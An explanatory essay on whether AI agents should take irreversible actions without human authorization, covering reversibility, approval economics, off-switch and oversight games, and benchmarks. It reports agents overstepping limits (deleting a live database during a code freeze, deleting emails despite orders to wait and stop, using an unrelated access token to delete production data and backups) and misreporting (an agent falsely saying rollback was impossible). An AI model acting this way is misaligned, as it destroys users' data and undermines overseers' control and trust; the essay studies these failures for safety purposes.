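# Is It Safe to Let AI Agents Take Irreversible Actions Without Human Authorization?

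## What is an irreversible action, and when does an agent take one on its own?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing files, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and work in a loop. The model reads the task, uses a tool (a "tool call"), reads the result and chooses the next call, often for many steps without human input. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. The definitions do have the ability to act in common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability as the one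 important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

Some of these actions are irreversible. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, nobody can restore it. Irreversible actions made up only about 0.8% of the tool calls sampled for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but companies already give agents the tools to take them.

Irreversible actions are rarely a problem with chatbots. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a chatbot's mistake as informational, because the user reads a wrong answer, notices the error and discards the answer. An agent's mistake is operational. The agent has altered the record or submitted the form by the time anyone reads about it, and its later steps may already build on the error.

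### An agent cleans up some storage

Consider a company that rents storage from a cloud provider in the form of volumes, which are virtual disks that the company attaches to its servers. Forgotten volumes cost money, so *Delete unattached Amazon EBS volumes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends reviewing and deleting them regularly. An engineer asks an agent to clean up the unused storage. The agent finds a volume that has been unattached for forty days, concludes that nobody needs it, and prepares to delete it, even though there is no backup.

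On AWS, the command to delete a storage volume is one line long and contains little besides the volume's identifier. Once the volume is deleted, its data is gone, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026).

The agent may well be right about the volume, but its evidence is thin. In AWS, the status "available" means only that no server has the volume attached. A disk that the finance team attaches once a quarter to close the books has the same status between uses as a disk that somebody abandoned three years ago.

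### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by how far their effects can be undone. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent and leave nothing to undo. An action is reversible if a second action can return the world exactly to its previous state, as deleting a newly created file does. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further step can remedy its effects within agreed limits. For example, an airline can cancel a ticket and keep a fee, or a shop can refund a charge. An action is irreversible if no such remedy exists or the remedy is too expensive to be worthwhile. The paper's examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

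Zhai and colleagues trace the scheme to the saga, a design from 1980s database research in which programmers split a long operation into steps and pair each step with another that compensates for it.

Strictly speaking, a compensable action is also irreversible, because the earlier state never comes back. "Compensable" refers to the cases where the people affected have a remedy they can accept. "Irreversible" on its own then refers to the remaining cases, where nobody available can restore the earlier state and nothing else makes up for the loss.

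Sources disagree about which actions are irreversible, and email is the usual example. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because a correction can follow it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification the same way. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes and puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the least recoverable one. Anthropic and IMDA both give outgoing messages as examples of irreversible actions. These views can each be right for some emails, since a correction repairs an invitation that gave the wrong time but not the disclosure of a salary list to a customer.

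Waghmare and Sufi also give the most usable test for exact restoration. It has three conditions:

1. Somebody or something recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The person or program responsible can write that state back with the access it already has, and without another person stepping in.
3. No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

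An action can meet one condition and fail the rest. For example, a complete log of every change may satisfy the first condition even if nobody can restore the data. The second condition is stricter than a company usually needs, since it hardly matters whether the agent or an administrator restores the volume, as long as the administrator is available. If only one person knows how to restore a backup, the company can't use it after she leaves.

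### The same command can be reversible or not

The three conditions concern the copies, people and onlookers around a command, not the command itself, so whether an action is reversible depends on both the action and its surroundings.

The storage volume is a good example. AWS's older help page *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?* stated that customers could not restore a deleted volume and could only rebuild it from a snapshot, a stored copy of its contents, if they had made one earlier. Since November 2025, customers have been able to set a rule that sends deleted volumes to a recycle bin, from which they can recover them intact within a retention period they choose (AWS, *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes*, 2025). Whether the same delete command destroys the data therefore depends on an account setting that the agent may never have checked.

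When the retention period ends, the deletion becomes permanent. A thirty-day period protects the company only against mistakes that somebody notices within thirty days. If the finance team next needs its disk on day ninety, it can no longer restore it from the recycle bin.

Copies do not help where the third condition fails. A deleted file can be restored if a backup exists, but deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, since reverting a local file does not retract a software release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. Waghmare and Sufi point out that restoring the saved version of a shared file can also do damage, because it may erase whatever a colleague has written since.

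### Severity and permission are separate matters

It is easy to slide from "irreversible" to "dangerous" or "forbidden". The three properties come apart, and each can occur without the other two.

Suppose the engineer tells the agent to delete an empty test volume that has no backup. The deletion is permanent, but it is permitted and harmless. Now suppose an agent with permission to update the payroll table multiplies every salary by ten. The error would be severe if it lasted until payday, but it is reversible, and a colleague notices it and restores the saved copy the same afternoon. Finally, suppose an agent corrects a typo in a document it was told to leave alone. The edit is unauthorized, but the harm is trivial and can be undone from the version history.

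Some companies score the properties separately. IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise software company, rated each type of internal IT request before letting an agent handle any of them. Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It rated password resets and similar requests, which make up 60% of the total, as low in severity and fully reversible, and the agent now handles them without an engineer. The agent does not handle production deployments or security changes, where a mistake would be severe and hard to reverse.

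Authorization is permission from the responsible person, either for one particular action or for a defined class of actions, and it can come at different times. The engineer can give it when the agent proposes the deletion. Software usually handles this with an approval prompt, which stops the agent until a person allows or refuses the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before each action by default, and users can switch to automatic approval.

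The engineer can also give permission in advance. AWS Compute Optimizer finds wasted resources, and according to AWS's *Enabling Automation*, a customer who turns on its automation authorizes it to delete volumes. The customer can then write rules for the program to delete them on a schedule. IMDA reports that Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has stricter controls on an agent that runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits which employee records the agent may use and how much money it may transfer, and the hardware blocks everything else.

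How well advance permission works depends on how it defines what the agent may do. Compute Optimizer uses a number of days. According to AWS's *Recommended actions*, it recommends deleting volumes that have been unattached for 32 days or more, and it takes a snapshot before deletion. The engineer's permission covers "unused" volumes, so somebody has to judge which volumes qualify. If the volume turns out to belong to the finance team, the permission never covered its deletion, even though the agent followed the instruction as it understood it. This is a case of overreach, meaning that an agent acts outside the authority its user granted, without anyone having hacked it or given it malicious instructions.

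Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would have had the agent stop earlier, because it could not confirm a fact on which the deletion depended and because nobody had explicitly approved that exact high-impact step. Requiring that approval for every deletion would also rule out Terminal 3's kind of advance permission. The requirement seems more reasonable when the permission depends on a word like "unused" than when it sets a fixed ceiling that hardware enforces.

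### From approving every step to approving none

How much a person takes part is a matter of design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It is distinct from capability: a very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The essay's five levels take their names from the user's role. Applied to the storage clean-up, they look like this:

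| Level | User's role | What happens to the volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer runs the clean-up and decides what to delete; the agent helps on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work, and the engineer can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the clean-up, and asks the engineer for advice and preferences along the way. |
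| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and stops only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off on a consequential action. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent deletes the volume. The engineer can read the log and has an emergency off-switch. |

IMDA uses a shortened version of this scale, in which an agent that otherwise works alone still needs approval before it deletes a database.

The safety question concerns level 5, applied to each action separately. An agent executes an action fully autonomously when no person approved that action beforehand. For example, an agent may ask for approval before every payment but delete storage volumes without asking, so its user is an observer for the deletions. Fully autonomous execution doesn't imply that the agent broke a rule. Compute Optimizer, an ordinary program, deletes volumes on a schedule with its customer's general permission, without anyone checking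 each volume first.

The observer has less control over irreversible actions than it may seem. An off-switch can prevent further deletions, but neither it nor the log can undo one that has already happened.

A user can also shift from approver to observer without anyone choosing this. At level 4, something has to determine which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which the essay lists as an open problem. If the agent has to decide and treats the deletion as routine housekeeping, it won't ask for approval, so the same misjudgment that makes the deletion a mistake also prevents the user from stopping it.

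### Judgment, checking and repair

The company loses its data for good only if the agent misjudges the volume, nobody stops the deletion, and no copy exists to restore from. So there are three questions: whether the agent judges well, whether someone else would catch its mistake, and whether anyone could repair the damage.

Good judgment is partly a matter of competence, such as checking who last used the disk. The rest is alignment, the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. Researchers use the word loosely, and also apply it to the research that pursues this goal. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several senses. In the least demanding one, a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. An agent that deletes every volume matching its instruction could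 meet that standard without being aligned in the fuller sense, because the engineer never meant to include the finance team's disk and would have said so if asked. *SPEAR* (2026) attributes this difficulty to people's intentions, which are rarely complete, stable or possible to specify in advance. If an action is reversible, the engineer can supply the missing part of the instruction after the first mistake, but after an irreversible deletion the data is already lost.

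The reviewer may be a person who answers an approval prompt, or a permission classifier, which is a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action. In either case, the important measure is the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through. The miss rate depends partly on the agent's own judgment. If the agent mistakenly describes the volume as "orphaned, safe to delete" in the approval prompt, the reviewer starts with false information.

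Better judgment cannot undo a wrong action. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a delivered email, which no improvement in planning can unsend; reducing the harm from a wrong action requires changing the tools or the order of the work. Compute Optimizer's snapshot is one such change. The program has no more information than the agent about who needs the disk, but if it deletes a volume that someone needs, the company can rebuild it from the snapshot.

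## Why does an action that cannot be undone need more certainty?

When an agent asks for approval, it uses up a little of somebody's time and sometimes avoids a loss. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, r the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of asking. Asking avoids an average loss of p × r × L, so it pays when

p × r × L > c

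Suppose that losing the finance team's disk would cost the company $500,000, that each question takes $5 of the engineer's time, and that she catches half of the wrong deletions, though the real rate would have to be measured. Asking then prevents an average loss of $250,000 × p, where p is the agent's chance of being wrong. This is more than $5 whenever p is above 1 in 50,000. An agent that is 99.99% sure should still ask, because its chance of being wrong is 1 in 10,000 and asking prevents an average loss of $25.

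Now suppose the company has switched on the recycle bin and would notice a mistake in time, so a wrong deletion costs only $50 in work to restore the volume. The threshold rises to 1 in 5, and an agent that is 90% sure can go ahead with the same evidence about the disk. It needs more certainty in the first case because the company would bear the whole loss instead of the cost of a repair.

Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. If an engineer refuses to delete an unused volume that costs $40 a month, keeping it for three years wastes $1,440. If f is the share of correct actions that the reviewer refuses and d is the cost of each such refusal, asking pays only when p × r × L exceeds c + (1 − p) × f × d. If the engineer refuses 2% of correct deletions, each question costs about $29 more on average, nearly six times the cost of the interruption itself. The threshold rises from 1 in 50,000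 to about 1 in 7,400, which is still a demanding standard.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies a similar rule to a robot that has to diagnose its own failure, and includes the chance that the human's answer is wrong. In the paper's units, the penalty is 3 for asking a question and an extra 10 for a wrong repair. A robot that diagnoses correctly 40% of the time should ask, because its expected total penalty is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80% accuracy it should act, because the expected penalty is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. Acting becomes the better choice above 59% accuracy. That threshold falls to 24% if the penalty for a question is 6, and if it is 10 the robot should never ask. This robot can act on fairly weak evidence because the penalty for a mistake is only about three times the penalty for a question, compared with 100,000 times for the storage volume.

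The catch rate r depends on whom the agent asks. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should consider whether help would improve the outcome, not only how confident it is. An engineer who knows no more about the disk than the agent does will catch almost no mistakes, while the finance manager would recognize the disk immediately. r is also hard to estimate from experience, because when the agent doesn't ask, the company doesn't find out whether asking would have helped.

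The value of c also isn't fixed, because people are busy and answer late. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent that lacks a piece of information does best to search for it first, ask after a certain number of failed searches, and often keep searching while it waits for the reply. For the storage volume, this means reading the attachment history and billing records, which may identify the owner, before asking anyone.

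### Small risks add up

The rule so far covers one deletion, but an agent may make thousands. If each of 1,000 irreversible actions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). Over 5,000 actions, the chance is more than 99%. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 actions, the agent needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per action, which would take a great many tests to establish.

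Reversible errors accumulate at the same rate, but the company can repair each one and carry on. Irreversible losses stay on the books.

An agent's errors are probably not independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. If the agent believes that a storage volume is unused because it has been unattached for forty days, it will be wrong about every disk in the account that is attached only once a quarter. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, looked for this kind of clustering in two sets of agent records. The first contained coding sessions, and they set aside 78 of these, with 52 incidents, for testing. The second contained 950 task runs, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. In both, a statistical model that took earlier incidents into account predicted later ones better than a model that ignored them. The analysis is exploratory and its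 incident labels are provisional.

Clustering changes the 63% figure because, at the same average error rate, clustered errors fall into fewer runs, but a run that has gone wrong once is likely to go wrong again. A first error is therefore a good reason to pause the agent, if somebody notices it. The supervision model that Yan and colleagues build on this finding assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. But with the finance team's disk, the first sign of trouble may come on day ninety, after the agent has deleted a dozen other disks on the same reasoning.

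*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simple model of how much review an agent needs when unreviewed errors feed into later actions. With the chosen parameters, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78% if the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and 8% if it is four fifths. Once the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, a person should review everything. The model is conceptual and assumes that review removes all the harm. Still, review is clearly worthwhile for the storage deletion, where an error rate of 1 in 1,000 makes the expected harm $500 and a review costs $5.

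### The value of waiting

The agent can also leave the volume alone for now. In the 1970s, economists worked out when waiting is worthwhile. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity.

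*Quasi-option value*, a chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains the idea with a forest and two periods. A government can clear the forest for farmland now, or keep it for one period and then decide. It knows what the crops are worth but will learn what the forest is worth only in the second period. If the forest turns out to be valuable, a government that waited can keep it and collect 320 in total, compared with 140 from clearing it late. If not, it can clear the forest and collect 140, compared with 60 from keeping it. A government that had promised to preserve the forest forever would get only 60 in the second case, and one that had cleared it at once could never collect the 320. The gain in expected benefit from keeping the choice open is called quasi-option value.

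The storage volume has the same structure. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the finance team needs it:

- Deleting it now carries an expected loss of $500.
- Keeping it for three years costs $1,440.
- Keeping it until the next quarter-end costs $120. If the finance team attaches it, the company keeps it; if not, the agent deletes it. Including the small chance of having to keep it for the full three years, the expected cost is about $121.

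Waiting is $379 cheaper than deleting the volume today, but someone who compares only the first two options will delete it today. Henry proved more generally that a planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages makes irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner does not dislike risk. The result applies to all-or-nothing choices like this one, but it can fail when the question is how much to invest.

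According to the OECD chapter, waiting has no value if nothing will be learned in the meantime. A thirty-day delay costs $40, and the company learns nothing if the delay ends before the quarter does, so the length of the wait should depend on when the owner would next use the disk. The chapter also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than valuing the forest correctly in the first place. The company may likewise gain more from estimating L better than from choosing a better delay.

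Sometimes delay is the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied a lake that continued pollution may damage permanently, and called the error in such cases a "sin of omission rather than commission". A regulator that controls the pollution can let it resume if the lake turns out to have been in no danger, but if the regulator waits and the fish die out, later controls may not bring them back.

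An agent can also do permanent harm by waiting. Suppose an agent that monitors a company's servers notices at three in the morning that an intruder is copying customer records. The company can restore a blocked account in the morning, but it can't retrieve the copied records, so waiting for approval would do more permanent harm than blocking the account. The economic argument favors whichever option leaves more choices open, which is usually, but not always, to hold back.

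This reasoning is less useful when both options are irreversible. The OECD chapter's example is climate policy, where acting commits money that nobody can recover and waiting allows more warming. If the agent could stop the intruder only by wiping the server, it would have to weigh one permanent loss against another, with very little time to gather more information.

### Learning without trial and error

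Where mistakes are permanent, the usual mathematics of learning gives little reason to expect that an agent will need less supervision as it gains experience. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every behavior to see what works. Researchers judge these algorithms by their regret, the gap between the agent's results and those of a reference policy. The standard goal is for the average regret per step to approach zero, but a single disaster in the first week has almost no effect on an average over a million steps.

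This works in the standard theory because the theory assumes that mistakes don't last. Either the agent's actions have no permanent effect, or the agent can always get back to a good position, or somebody periodically resets it. None of these assumptions holds for an agent that deletes disks to find out which ones people needed.

Intelligence alone does not solve the problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither cannot tell them apart without outside information. In both papers, this information comes from a mentor, a supervisor who, when asked, shows the agent what he or she would do in the current situation.

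In the 2024 paper, the agent meets a new situation at each step and either acts or asks. Its payoff for the step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent never sees this probability, because in practice it can only observe whether a catastrophe happened. Its objective is the product of the payoffs over all steps, which is the chance of getting through the whole period unharmed. A payoff of 0.999 at every step gives a high average, but the product over 1,000 steps is 37%, as calculated above. A single payoff of zero makes the product zero.

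Regret is then the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to approach zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

The first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent's regret approaches one if its rate of asking the mentor falls to zero. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty.

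The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't learn anything about one section from the mentor's answer in another. As a rough example, if the agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions, it asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those sections, and it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. With the steepest penalty in the construction, each wrong action carries only a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

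The second result is positive, and it requires two conditions:

1. Similar situations call for similar actions. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a situation that differs only a little. The paper calls this local generalization.
2. The mentor's policy is learnable. It belongs to a known family of policies simple enough that an agent could learn it from examples if no mistake were catastrophic.

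Neither condition is enough by itself. The bad case above satisfies the first one, but the mentor's policy in it becomes more complicated over time. A learnable policy also doesn't help if a tiny difference between two situations can turn a safe action into a fatal one.

When both conditions hold, a fairly simple algorithm works. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random moments, and gives less weight to candidates that disagree with the answers. It normally follows a candidate chosen according to these weights, but first checks whether the situation resembles an earlier one in which the mentor chose the same action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor. The learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and the check limits the harm from each one because the agent acts alone only where the first condition bounds the damage. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that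 both the total regret and the rate of asking then go to zero.

The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to doing a job well. Its agent earns rewards in a world without resets, where some moves permanently rule out others. The comparison with the mentor is also stricter. Both start from the same place and live with the consequences of their own earlier choices, so an agent that has ruined its prospects isn't judged only on how well it acts afterward. The average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks the mentor for help still go to zero. Part of the proof shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe, in the sense of the 2024 paper, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

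Real deployments don't come close to meeting the conditions. Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because of the number of questions it asks, which depends on how many features describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one feature, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred. The rate of questions eventually falls to zero, but an agent in situations with a hundred relevant features would take a very long time to become self-sufficient. Starting the agent with past examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

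The similarity condition is harder to judge. If the agent describes volumes by size, age and status, an abandoned disk and the finance team's disk look nearly identical but require opposite actions, so the agent could mistake the finance team's disk for a familiar case. The 2025 paper discusses a similar worry about X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry about the same risk, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description should treat the two as different. The agent can be given this description, but it must be able to measure how far a new case is from the old ones. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

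The 2025 theory also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant to its situation, but the fact that matters here is in the finance team's calendar. And a guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor is of little use if the mentor is unreliable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor is available. An engineer who misses half of the wrong deletions doesn't meet that standard. Narrow, repetitive work such as the password resets at Dayos probably comes closest to the theory's conditions, but mistakes there are easy to repair anyway.

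### The off-switch game

All of this assumes that the agent asks when it should. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a machine a reason to ask. In the game, a robot is meant to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

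Suppose for now that the human always judges correctly. She permits the action when it benefits her and stops it when it doesn't, so a robot that waits for her keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with zero. In the earlier volume example, deletion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $500,000 and otherwise saves $1,440. Deleting at once is worth about $939 on average, while waiting for a perfect reviewer is worth about $1,439. The $500 difference is p × L, which is what the decision rule gives when r = 1 and asking costs nothing.

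With such a reviewer, the robot never loses by waiting. Even if it is very confident, it gains by waiting unless it is certain whether the action is good or bad.

The advantage of waiting for approval also shrinks when the human makes mistakes. If the engineer catches half of the wrong deletions and refuses 2% of the right ones, waiting is worth about $1,160, which is still more than acting alone. If she refuses 20% of the right ones, waiting is worth $901, and a robot acting only in her interests should delete the volume without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

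The paper's general formula assumes that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. The gain from waiting is then one term minus another. The first term is the variance of those beliefs multiplied by how strongly the human's decisions respond to the action's true value. The second is the size of the expected benefit or harm multiplied by the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If a reviewer approves or refuses at random, the first term is zero and the robot has no reason to consult her. The paper's main model of human error optimistically assumes that the human mostly errs when little is at stake. An engineer who clicks through a list of routine deletions may well approve the $500,000 mistake as readily as the harmless ones.

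An agent's doubt has to match its actual chance of being wrong. An overconfident agent is hard to correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with more doubt than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from, which is a reason not to make agents so unsure that they always ask. For the storage volume, the agent has to tell an error rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, since they fall on opposite sides of the original threshold.

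The game also models an ideal agent, which calculates expected benefits for a person and treats her decision as evidence. A language model trained in other ways may not reason like this. The human is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had other sources, it might have a reason to disable the switch, look up the answer and then decide for itself.

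Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) turn the single decision into a repeated one, in which the agent chooses whether to act or ask and the human chooses whether to trust or check. They prove that if the two players' interests are linked in a particular way, and asking is burdensome enough, a move toward autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. They also trained two language models to play the two roles in simulated tasks, such as granting access to a smart lock, and the pair learned to commit fewer safety violations. The guarantee holds only if designers set the penalties to satisfy its conditions. In this game, the human cannot override an action the agent takes without asking,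 even if she chose to check.

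## How often do current agents take steps they were not authorized to take?

The off-switch game and the algorithms that learn from a mentor concern agents that ask when they should, but agents in use today sometimes act without asking, even when their users have told them to wait. Three deletions that drew wide attention in 2025 and 2026 show how this happens, and several benchmarks measure how often it happens in tests.

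### Three deletions

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying out the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a code freeze, so nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent still had access to the database, so the freeze protected the data only if the agent followed it. Replit's chief executive said that such a deletion should never be possible, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

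The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and The Stack noted that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that covers database changes. The deletion was reversible, but Lemkin would have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, used OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer, to set up an agent that would suggest which emails to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This worked for weeks on a test inbox. In February 2026 she connected her real inbox, which was large enough to trigger compaction, meaning that the software condensed the earlier part of the session to fit the model's limit on how much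 text it can take in at once. Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent started deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but does not say whether Yue got anything back. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete emails and kept going despite repeated commands to stop. Either way, Yue could learn little about the real inbox from weeks of successful testing, because the test inbox was never big enough to cause the failure.

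The third deletion happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. With a single command, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

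Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It had found a working key and used it, which is a different fault from forgetting an instruction. Railway's system could not distinguish access from authorization, so it processed the command as it would have processed one from the company's own scripts.

When Crane wrote his account, he did not yet know whether the data could be recovered. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and he had spent a Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. Three days after the deletion, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all of its data again. He explains that Railway keeps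 off-site disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

At least two of the three deletions turned out to be reversible, but not because of anything either agent did. The Replit agent reported that recovery was impossible, and the PocketOS agent had deleted both the live data and the backups stored on the same volume.

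Similar reports continue to appear about newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary copy. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an agent in Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

### What a confession is worth

The agents at Replit and PocketOS both explained their actions in writing. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane presents the list as an admission on the record.

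The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model writes an explanation by producing text that fits what came before. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the session already contained the rules, the command and a question that implied a serious mistake. An apology listing the broken rules fits that context, whatever led the model to choose the command. Another model that had never touched the database could probably write much the same confession from the transcript.

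Only some parts of an agent's confession are easy to verify. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before the deletion, and the log of its tool calls would show whether that is true. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which the log could not confirm. In the exchange where it apologized, Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data could be restored.

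The confession can also lead people to the wrong fix. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted in it forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume through Railway violates the spirit of that rule, but the rule doesn't mention storage. Someone who reads the confession as a case of broken rules might just restate the rule more forcefully, when it needs to cover more kinds of destructive actions.

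Incidents like these show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. People are more likely to report a lost database than a correct deletion, and they may never notice smaller oversteps, such as an agent archiving an email it was only supposed to flag. Outsiders also don't know how many tasks agents carry out in total. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8% of sampled tool calls were irreversible, but this figure doesn't measure how many of those calls were unauthorized.

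### Unauthorized actions under test

A benchmark avoids these problems by giving every agent the same tasks and recording every run. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, which is built from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions.

Each case is a contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the task, and the specific actions that the instruction did not authorize. In one case, a user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and to consult an online forum. This authorizes the agent to read the forum but not to post from the user's account. In the run that the paper describes, the agent completed the task by reporting the correct fix, but it had first broken the contract by posting some of the user's sensitive code in a reply on the forum.

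The researchers then created 242 variations by changing one element of a task at a time, such as its setting, the harm an unauthorized action would do, or the pressure on the agent to overstep, for a total of 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance, travel and healthcare. Some of the pressures resemble those in the incidents. For example, a task may contain so much ordinary material that the agent loses an early detail limiting what it may do, as happened with Yue's inbox. Another task offers a forbidden shortcut that takes fewer steps than the permitted route.

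The tests run in a simulated environment where no access controls block the forbidden action, so only the agent's own behavior can prevent it. The task can always be finished in a permitted way. A language model plays the user, replying only when the agent contacts it and refusing permission for anything outside the contract.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the programs that run a model in a loop and connect it to its tools. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same OpenAI harness. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs, and a person who labeled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed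 with it on 97.

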